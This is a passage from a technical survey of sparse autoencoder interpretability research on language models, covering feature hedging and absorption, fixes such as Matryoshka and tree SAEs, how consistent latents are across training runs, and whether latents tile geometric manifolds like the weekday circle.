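$$\mathbb{E}[hh^\top] = \begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

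That vector is about (0.97, 0.23), close to the ratio found in the experiment. Its error is 0.038, because it reconstructs the parent alone slightly worse but does better when both features are present. The mixed latent fires on the same inputs as before, and a higher sparsity penalty doesn't correct the mixing.

Other kinds of correlation also cause hedging. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of the second. When they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, a high penalty did prevent mixing, because a mixed latent would have fired on additional inputs. When they were independent, the latent was correct and the SAE's constant term absorbed the average of the missing feature.

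To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had contained parts of features the SAE had missed, their directions should shift along those of the new latents. The researchers measured this shift and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. The remaining shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and stayed above zero even with 65,536 latents. However, ordinary splitting would also shift the old directions, for example when an "L" latent becomes a "capital L" latent, so the measure doesn't separate hedging from splitting.

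A smaller SAE has less absorption but more hedging, and a larger one has the reverse, so changing the size alone cannot reduce both. Hedging affects both the encoder and the decoder, whereas absorption alters the parent latent's encoder but leaves its decoder correct.

### Splits without a clear meaning

Some divisions don't correspond to any distinction a person would recognise. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a book to someone. GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. One relevant attribute, whether that name comes first or second, is binary.

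The researchers computed one vector for each value of each attribute by averaging activations. Swapping one value's vector for another's usually had the same effect on the model's answer as substituting the activation from a sentence with the other value. The attributes therefore have simple linear representations. Yet SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence tended to learn many more than two latents for a binary attribute, and none of these latents had a clear meaning on its own. This *over-splitting* also appeared in toy models.

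Dividing a concept among several latents makes editing harder. One supervised vector was enough to represent a value, but with SAEs trained on general text, noticeable control often required changing 32 or more latents. Dorrell's argument offers a plausible explanation. Activations that have the same value for the attribute still differ in other ways, and giving each cluster of them its own latent lowers the loss, whether or not the cluster has a name. The clusters could also be parts of a curved structure, in which case the latents may make sense only as a group.

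### Which latents are reliable detectors?

Splitting a concept is harmless for detection if the researcher can find all of its latents. A word starts with "L" if either of the two "L" latents fires, and the distinction between capitals and lower case may even be useful. Deleting the concept also requires finding both latents.

Absorption is harder to notice. The parent's latent in the toy example has perfect precision, but it misses one in five cases. Researchers often interpret a latent by reading the examples on which it fires most strongly, and these would all be correct. The missing cases may be spread over many narrow latents, as with "short", so nobody would know to add those latents to the detector. This is a serious weakness for a safety monitor, because the unusual forms of a behaviour may be the ones it most needs to catch.

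The parent latent's decoder direction can remain usable even when the latent is not. In the toy model, reading the activation along this direction gives 1 whether or not the child is present, because only the encoder has changed. In a real network, overlap with other features would add errors to this reading. Hedging is worse in this respect because it mixes some of the correlated feature into the decoder direction, so steering with that direction adds some of that feature too.

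Labelled examples can reveal the cases a latent misses, but anyone with enough examples can also train a probe, and the probes identified first letters better than the latents did. An SAE is most valuable for concepts that nobody has thought to label, but its recall is hard to measure for those concepts.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy changes the loss so that general latents must reconstruct activations without the specific ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train a series of nested dictionaries, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones. In their largest SAE, which had 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 had to reconstruct each activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The training loss sums the reconstruction errors at all five sizes.

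The toy model shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's latent. If that latent doesn't fire when the child is present, the dictionary misses both features in 5% of inputs, so the expected error is 0.10. If it fires whenever the parent is present, the expected error is 0.05. The extra error from absorption outweighs the reduction in activation strength unless the sparsity penalty is large.

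In Gemma 2 2B, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design, at the same average of 40 active latents. It needed one latent per first letter instead of three. It reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of their variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE's latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once the name had its own latent. The nested SAE also had a "Lily" latent, but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

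But the smallest dictionary in the toy example is the same single-latent SAE that produced hedging. Tilting the parent's latent towards the child would lower its error further, from 0.05 to 0.038. *Feature Hedging* therefore argues that nested SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. It proposes adjusting each level's weight in the loss, which improves the balance but eliminates neither problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same general latents in separate training runs.

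### Trees and similarity penalties

A more direct remedy builds the hierarchy into the SAE. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), a child latent can fire only if its assigned parent also fires. A nested reconstruction loss trains the levels together, and training periodically moves inactive children to other parents.

A pair can satisfy the firing rule without being meaningful. For example, a latent for times of day and weekdays was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both decoder directions to align with a probe for the child concept, which ruled out this pair. Their SAEs matched or exceeded earlier designs on several benchmarks, including absorption and reconstruction, and found more coherent parent-child pairs. But the tree is built into the SAE's design, so finding one after training doesn't show that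 the language model organises its features in a tree.

Jin and colleagues leave the dictionary flat and add a penalty called *cross-sample consistency regularisation*, or C2R. It compares each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar. For such a pair, it takes the square root of each latent's summed squared strengths over a batch of inputs, adds the two results and multiplies by the squared cosine similarity:

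$$\rho^2\left(\lVert Z_1\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_2\rVert_2\right)$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the latents' strengths across the batch, and $\rho$ is the latents' cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero. For 100 inputs from the toy model, the sum in brackets is 7.24 for separate latents and 7.63 for absorbed ones. The squared similarity is 0 for the separate pair and 0.5 for the absorbed pair, so the penalties are 0 and 3.8. The ordinary sparsity penalty, by contrast, is lower for the absorbed pair. Jin and colleagues prove that the bracketed sum discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they examined.

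C2R was compared with other designs in five training runs on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 100 active latents. OrtSAE, one of those other designs, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire.

| Design | Absorption rate | Average highest cosine similarity | Latents per first letter | Output fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
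| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |

Output fidelity is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does as much damage as setting the activations to zero. C2R cut absorption by about two thirds without reducing fidelity. The paper says C2R had the lowest absorption, but the Matryoshka SAE had less and lost only 0.0024 in fidelity. On larger models, absorption was lowest with C2R on Qwen3 8B and with the Matryoshka SAE on Llama 3 8B.

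Matryoshka also scored highest, at 0.117, in a practical test that removed a misleading cue from a classifier by deleting the responsible latents. C2R scored 0.105 and BatchTopK scored 0.035. The absorption rates in all these comparisons were measured on latents for first letters, so they may not predict how often a latent for deception or bias would fail.

C2R also makes the questionable assumption that similar decoder directions indicate redundancy. In Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, distinct words that occurred together had overlapping directions. An SAE that represented those features accurately would have similar decoder directions too, and C2R would push them apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions partly align. The composition score improves whenever cosine similarity falls, so it can't reveal this damage.

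## Do larger dictionaries or repeated runs converge on the same latents?

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries keep changing as they grow, and repeated training runs don't give the same set of latents, although a good part of each dictionary does recur. Estimates of that part range from 30% to 94%, depending on the SAE and on what researchers count as the same latent. If a network had one correct list of features and SAEs could find it, a large enough dictionary should stop changing as it grows, and a second run should give the same latents in a different order.

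### Adding latents from a larger dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Their method, *SAE stitching*, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent is *novel*, meaning it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, it is a *reconstruction latent*, which duplicates information the smaller SAE already had and so has to replace the corresponding latents rather than be added to them. For example, suppose a small SAE has latents for "blue" and "square". Adding a "triangle" latent improves its reconstruction of triangles, but adding a "blue square" latent doubles the length of every reconstructed blue square.

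Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error, while adding those above 0.7 tended to increase it. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close counterpart in the smallest SAE, and adding them cut the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%. One latent without a counterpart fires on "make sure". The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent fired than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher.

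Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents, and the error fell on average at each step. The same procedure worked for two public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the useful similarity threshold there was 0.4. A similarity of 0.5 would therefore count as a match in Gemma but not in the first model. This matters because later studies of random seeds use 0.7 for every model.

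Novel latents show that small SAEs are incomplete. The error was still falling among the largest GPT-2 dictionaries, from 1.21 to 1.14 when the size doubled from 49,152 latents. But a lower error doesn't prove that the SAE has learned another feature. Dorrell's argument about optimal dictionaries implies that an extra latent can also lower the error by matching a common combination of features more closely, so the error could keep falling even after the dictionary contains every feature.

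### Taking latents apart

A large dictionary could capture every feature and still contain latents that can be broken into smaller parts. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a rugby latent included sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

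The language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time when given only descriptions of the latent's parts, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the parts with those latents and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. Large SAEs therefore seem to combine the latents of smaller ones, which the sparsity penalty encourages.

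However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave out much of what makes each latent distinct. The Einstein direction might also overlap with the one for scientists because the two concepts often occur together. In Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, "Christmas" overlapped with "December" for this reason, though December isn't a component of Christmas. The decompositions are good evidence that latents in large SAEs aren't atomic as vectors, but they don't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

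### Training again with another seed

A dictionary's size limits what it can represent, so a fairer test of uniqueness keeps the size fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the decoder and encoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

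By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. EleutherAI, the researchers' organisation, had reported 53% in an earlier blog post. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Most pairs were either clearly similar or nearly unrelated, and the threshold of 0.7 excluded over 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder pairings disagreed.

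Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where it fired with 86.5% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in another run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A single run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would want to find.

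The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or let more latents fire at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each activation. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, which helps to explain why they found a match for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size.

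### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With only two runs, researchers can't tell a latent that appears half the time from one that appears almost never. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents of which 64 could fire at once. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar decoder direction:

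$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $d_j^{(s)}$ is direction $j$ in run $s$, and the bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. This *reappearance rate* averaged about 0.75. Around 52% of latents were *stable*, with a rate of at least 0.95, and around 10% were *unstable*, with a rate of at most 0.05. With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

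Deleting a random set of stable latents raised both the reconstruction error and the model's prediction loss much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but the larger unstable set still fired about 1.6 times as often in total, so it had more opportunities to affect the results.

A language model also described latents in the two groups differently. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent fired on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one fired on "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

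These effects are averages over ordinary text. Deleting a latent that matters only in one rare situation would barely change the average loss, so the test doesn't show that every unstable latent is unimportant.

### Different latents in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable latents are often different ways of dividing up the same region. Suppose part of the activation varies evenly in all directions within a plane. Three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct any point in that plane, using at most two of them at a time. Turning all three by 60 degrees gives a set that works equally well, yet no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. If two SAEs each learn one of these sets, the sets share no latents by the 0.7 rule, although they cover the same plane.

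The researchers tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features general directions and put the other 20 in one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 features in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents' directions had an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of the layer's 768, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also described other runs' unstable latents almost as well as that run's own. But this subspace has 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than a plane, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it, so chance alone would produce a lot of overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way. Latents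 that tile a curved object could behave similarly.

### Why 30% and 0.75 are compatible

The two headline figures measure nearly the same thing, because the mean reappearance rate is the average share of an SAE's latents that find a match in one other run. They come from different SAEs and different matching rules:

| Study | Model | Latents | Condition for a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
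| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Several sizes | Decoder similarity above 0.7 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder pairings agree, both similarities at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | The same strict rule | 30% |

One difference between the rules is that Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents match the same partner, while Paulo and Belrose allowed each partner only one match. The set of matched latents hardly changed when Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one pairing, or when Paulo and Belrose let latents share a partner.

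The condition on the encoder may matter more, because two latents can add the same direction but fire on different inputs. Absorption, for example, changes a parent latent's encoder but not its decoder. If two child latents absorb part of the parent's role in one run but not in another, the parent's encoder directions in the two runs are $p - c_1 - c_2$ and $p$. When the parent direction $p$ and the child directions $c_1$ and $c_2$ are perpendicular and equally long, the decoders have a cosine similarity of 1 and the encoders only 0.58. Gerasimov and colleagues would count this as a match, but Paulo and Belrose would not. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their own SAEs, though they note that their test may not suit the part of the network they studied.

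Model and size also contribute, since the strict rule alone gives 42% in one case and 30% in the other. But the effect of size varies. Under the looser rule, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2 and raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. The Llama result therefore doesn't show that large dictionaries always agree less. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the looser and the stricter measure for the same SAEs, so readers can separate the effect of the rule from that of the model.

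### What makes two latents the same?

Latents can be compared by when they fire and how they affect the output, as well as by decoder similarity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 but never fire on the same input, or a similarity of 0 but always fire together in fixed proportion. As with steering vectors, perpendicular directions can also have the same effect on the output. Researchers who want to delete or steer with a latent should therefore compare effects as well as directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the model's output, alongside how many have similar decoders.

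Pairing also hides splits, because a latent with two partial counterparts has to match one of them or neither. Suvorikova and colleagues instead give each latent a weight, its average squared strength, and distribute that weight among the latents of the other SAE. They choose the distribution with the lowest total penalty, where sending weight to a less similar latent is penalized more. In the earlier absorption example, the method sends 80% of the weight of an unabsorbed parent latent to the absorbed SAE's narrower parent latent and 20% to its child latent. These shares describe the relationship better than a yes-or-no match, but they are harder to interpret in a full dictionary, where thousands of other latents can also receive the weight.

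### The case for measuring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want researchers to report agreement between runs whenever they report reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $\sigma$:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(a_i,\,a'_{\sigma(i)})\big|$$

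Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the decoder directions of two SAEs with $n$ latents each. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M scored about 0.80. This score is the average similarity across pairs of latents, so it doesn't give the fraction of latents the SAEs share. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the score would be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7.

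One argument for the proposal is that describing thousands of latents takes a lot of work, which researchers have to repeat for each new SAE if the latents don't recur. Steering and unlearning also rely on the chosen latent not being an accident of one run. Another argument is that consistency can help designers choose how many latents should fire at once. Reconstruction always improves as more fire, so it can't be used to pick a number, whereas consistency in Song and colleagues' artificial data was highest at an intermediate number. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability rose with training at 64 and 128 active latents but stayed near zero throughout training at 256.

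Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each latent in a pair and rate how alike the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

Checking whether latents recur means paying for at least a second training run. Song and colleagues say that two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate, but accept that a one-off project may do better to spend the money on longer training. Most of the expense may also be avoidable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would recur, with an AUROC of 0.869.

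A more serious problem is that common latents are more consistent than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. They warn that researchers who trust only consistent latents may overlook features related to minority groups and less common languages. Such researchers may also overlook features related to rare kinds of dangerous behaviour.

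The measure also ranks SAE designs differently across studies. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones, while Paulo and Belrose, and separately Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues averaged over every latent, including many in their ReLU SAEs that rarely fired and matched poorly. The ReLU SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison agreed well but explained only 83% of the variance with 62 active latents, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with 64. Comparing designs at equal reconstruction quality and reporting rare latents separately would make the results easier to reconcile.

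### Ordering the latents

One way to get more agreement is to constrain the order of the latents during training. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends Matryoshka SAEs, in which latents added at the same nested size can swap places without changing the loss. An ordered SAE treats every position as a possible cut-off, so the first latent has to be useful alone, the first two useful together, and so on, which gives each latent a definite place in the list.

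The ordered SAE worked well on artificial data with 100 known features. Agreement between runs was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary SAE, and agreement with the true features was 0.81, compared with 0.48. The ordered SAE also, unexpectedly, had the lowest reconstruction error, but in a second artificial test it had a higher error than other designs.

The gain was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 4,096 latents. The order of the latents was similar across runs, and the earliest latents matched more closely than those of Matryoshka SAEs. Over the whole dictionary, however, the ordered SAEs' latents matched less closely than the Matryoshka SAEs' did, and their reconstruction was slightly worse. The researchers compared versions with similar reconstruction errors, so the weaker match isn't just a result of a poorer fit. Ordering seems to make a small set of early latents more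 reproducible and the rest less so.

### Pooling several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues combined runs instead. They collected the decoder directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They used these as the starting dictionary of a new SAE and trained it briefly on about two million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the directions that reappeared least did worse than one trained for the same time from random weights.

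On standard benchmarks, the pooled SAE did slightly better than an ordinary SAE when a probe could use only its best latent (0.673 vs. 0.656) and when a language model had to describe its latents (0.850 vs. 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests that delete latents to change what a classifier relies on (0.258 vs. 0.269 and 0.090 vs. 0.107).

Selecting latents because they recur and then finding that they recur is partly circular. The informative result is that the selection worsened reconstruction so little. Pooling therefore does better than ordering on this point, but it requires several full training runs, and its success doesn't show that a single run could do the same. During the brief extra training, some latents also drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Some unstable directions seem to lower the reconstruction loss, so a dictionary of only stable latents may not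 quite minimise it.

### Does agreement show that a latent is real?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in the preprint of *Position* that a latent found in run after run is more likely to be a stable abstraction from the data than an artefact of one run. This is reasonable when the runs are independent, but runs that share starting weights are not. *Archetypal* SAEs, which tie each decoder direction to representative points in the data, agreed more across runs than ordinary SAEs, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows that the agreement came from starting every run from the same cluster averages. On the vision model DINOv2, the mismatch between runs was 0.433 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starting weights, 0.243 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.068 for ordinary TopK SAEs started from the shared averages.

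Wang and colleagues similarly found that two ordered SAEs with the same seed agreed closely even when trained on different text, apparently because many of the later latents had barely moved from their starting values. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, its widely used public collection for Gemma 2, had the same seed. Studies that match latents between these SAEs may therefore find more agreement than they would between independent runs.

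Independent runs still share an architecture, a dataset and a loss, which might be enough to produce agreement. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so most of the agreement in the real model depends on something GPT-2 learned. Automatic descriptions could still score highly on the random model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a related finding that dictionaries of random features match trained SAEs on several common tests. Checking stability therefore catches a failure that those tests miss. The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check", and the experiment with random weights supports its use as a null check.

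Agreement between runs is harder to defend as a filter for faithfulness, because every run can make the same mistake. In the earlier drawings where every square happened to be blue, good training runs would all find the compound "blue square" latent, although it is the wrong one. Absorption has the same cause, so an SAE's "starts with S" latent could fail to activate on the word "short" in every run.

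Disagreement between runs is equally weak evidence that the latents are wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The best 80 latents in each SAE matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. The score between runs also includes the 80 spare latents, which each run used differently.

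A better test would vary what the runs have in common. Wang and colleagues varied the training text, comparing SAEs trained on two different collections, which lowered their agreement scores by about 0.1 to 0.2. A latent that recurs across different texts, losses and designs is much less likely to be a product of any one of them. But every design discussed here rebuilds activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, so agreement among them can't test whether that is the right description of the network.

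## Are the divided latents pieces of a larger geometric object?

Fixed directions may be the wrong units for describing concepts that vary continuously. Hue runs from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red, so placing it on a straight line would separate two neighbouring colours. A circle keeps every hue next to its neighbours. A smooth, low-dimensional shape like this is called a *manifold*. If a model stores hue on one, an SAE's latents for orange, yellow and green may each represent part of that manifold.

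### Days, temperatures and colours

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the best-known example of latents that form a larger geometric object in GPT-2. They grouped an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. One group produced a circle with the days of the week in order. They then changed a day's position on such a circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the models' answers to questions about adding days changed to match. The models therefore use the circle to identify the day in a question.

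Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for more shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They varied one value in a fixed sentence, such as the temperature outside, and plotted the activations along their main axes of variation. Temperatures formed a line, days a circle, and about 900 colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it.

They also tested whether these positions affect the output. They moved an activation in small steps from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday and asked the model what day it was. The probability shifted smoothly from Wednesday to Thursday. This is only weak evidence for a continuous shape, because a network's outputs change continuously along any path through activation space. The probability could shift gradually even if the model never uses the points in between.

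Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a curve through the seven averages in layer 28 of the same model. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the likely answer along the way, whereas steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. The order of the days on the circle therefore affects the model's answers, at least this close to the output.

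### A ring or seven points?

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in layer 2, where the rest of the network still has to process the change. The output barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between. They suggest that layer 28 gives smooth results because changes there feed almost directly into the output scores.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything the model might store between two days. Time of day was a candidate because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" moves a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway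 to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane shifted it by one to two hours.

When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved from one day's position towards the centre of the circle, so it didn't fill the gap between the days either. In 32,799 excerpts of web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

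The weekday circle looks like seven points in a ring, with nothing meaningful between them. That makes sense for a concept with seven values, but it is little evidence about temperature or colour, which Gupta and colleagues didn't test.

A model may also compute with a different shape from the one easiest to see. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into a plain addition prompt, the model often answered 14. The circle of possible answers appeared only several layers after the sum.

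### Adding shapes together

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear picture to an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the shape for concept $i$, $m_i$ is a point on it, and $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input. For a sentence about a warm Wednesday in 1994, the sum would include a point on the temperature line, a point on the weekday circle and a point on the curve for years. If every shape is a ray from zero, the formula reduces to the earlier sum of strengths times directions.

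An SAE can represent one of these shapes in several ways:

| | Latents used for the whole shape | Latents active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the dimensions the shape spans | The same small group everywhere |
| Shattering | Many, each covering its own patch | One or very few |
| Dilution | Many, with overlapping patches | Several, changing gradually along the shape |

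Shattering and dilution are both forms of *tiling*, in which each latent covers only part of the shape.

Capture is harder than it appears from the table. A circle spans two dimensions, but latent strengths in an SAE can't be negative, so two perpendicular latents reach only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. The SAE's constant term could shift the region they can reach to cover the whole circle. But the SAE adds that constant for every input, so both latents would have to fire to cancel it even when the text mentions no day. A sparsity penalty therefore pushes an ordinary SAE towards tiling.

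### Many ways to cover a circle

Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and an SAE has $n$ evenly spaced latents in its plane. Any point lies between two neighbouring latents, and the right mixture of those two rebuilds it exactly. The average total strength needed is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

| Latents | Share of the circle on which each fires | Average total strength |
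|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1/12 | 1.01 |

Each additional latent lowers the penalty by less. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* when they trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle, and the loss fell slightly as the tiles became narrower.

Rotating the whole set of latents changes neither the error nor the average strength, as in the earlier example of three latents in a plane. Bhalla and colleagues therefore suggest that two training runs can learn different latents without either being wrong.

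However, the same example shows the limits of this explanation. With four or more evenly spaced latents on the circle, every latent in one run is within 45 degrees of a latent in the other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. With eight, the minimum is 0.92. The usual threshold of 0.7 would count all of these as matches, although the matched latents fire on partly different inputs. A finely tiled circle should therefore make two runs look more alike. The disagreement is larger when the tiling is very coarse, or when the shape spans many dimensions and needs far more latents to have one near every direction.

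The argument also requires the activations to fill the circle. If they occupy only seven points, as the weekdays seem to, a dictionary with one latent on each day can represent each activation with a total latent strength of 1. Rotating the latents so that each day falls midway between two of them raises the total to 1.11. If at least seven latents are available for the circle, training therefore has a clear best solution, and separate runs should reach it.

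Tiling could also crowd out other features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common manifold took so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. But when they varied the points' distance from zero as well as their angle, their SAEs stopped tiling the shape. This is probably because a latent fires above a fixed threshold, which selects a wider arc of points further from zero. Engels and colleagues found that distance from zero also varies in the weekday activations, which lie on a cone rather than a flat circle. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs on real models waste latents by tiling.

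### The synthetic benchmark

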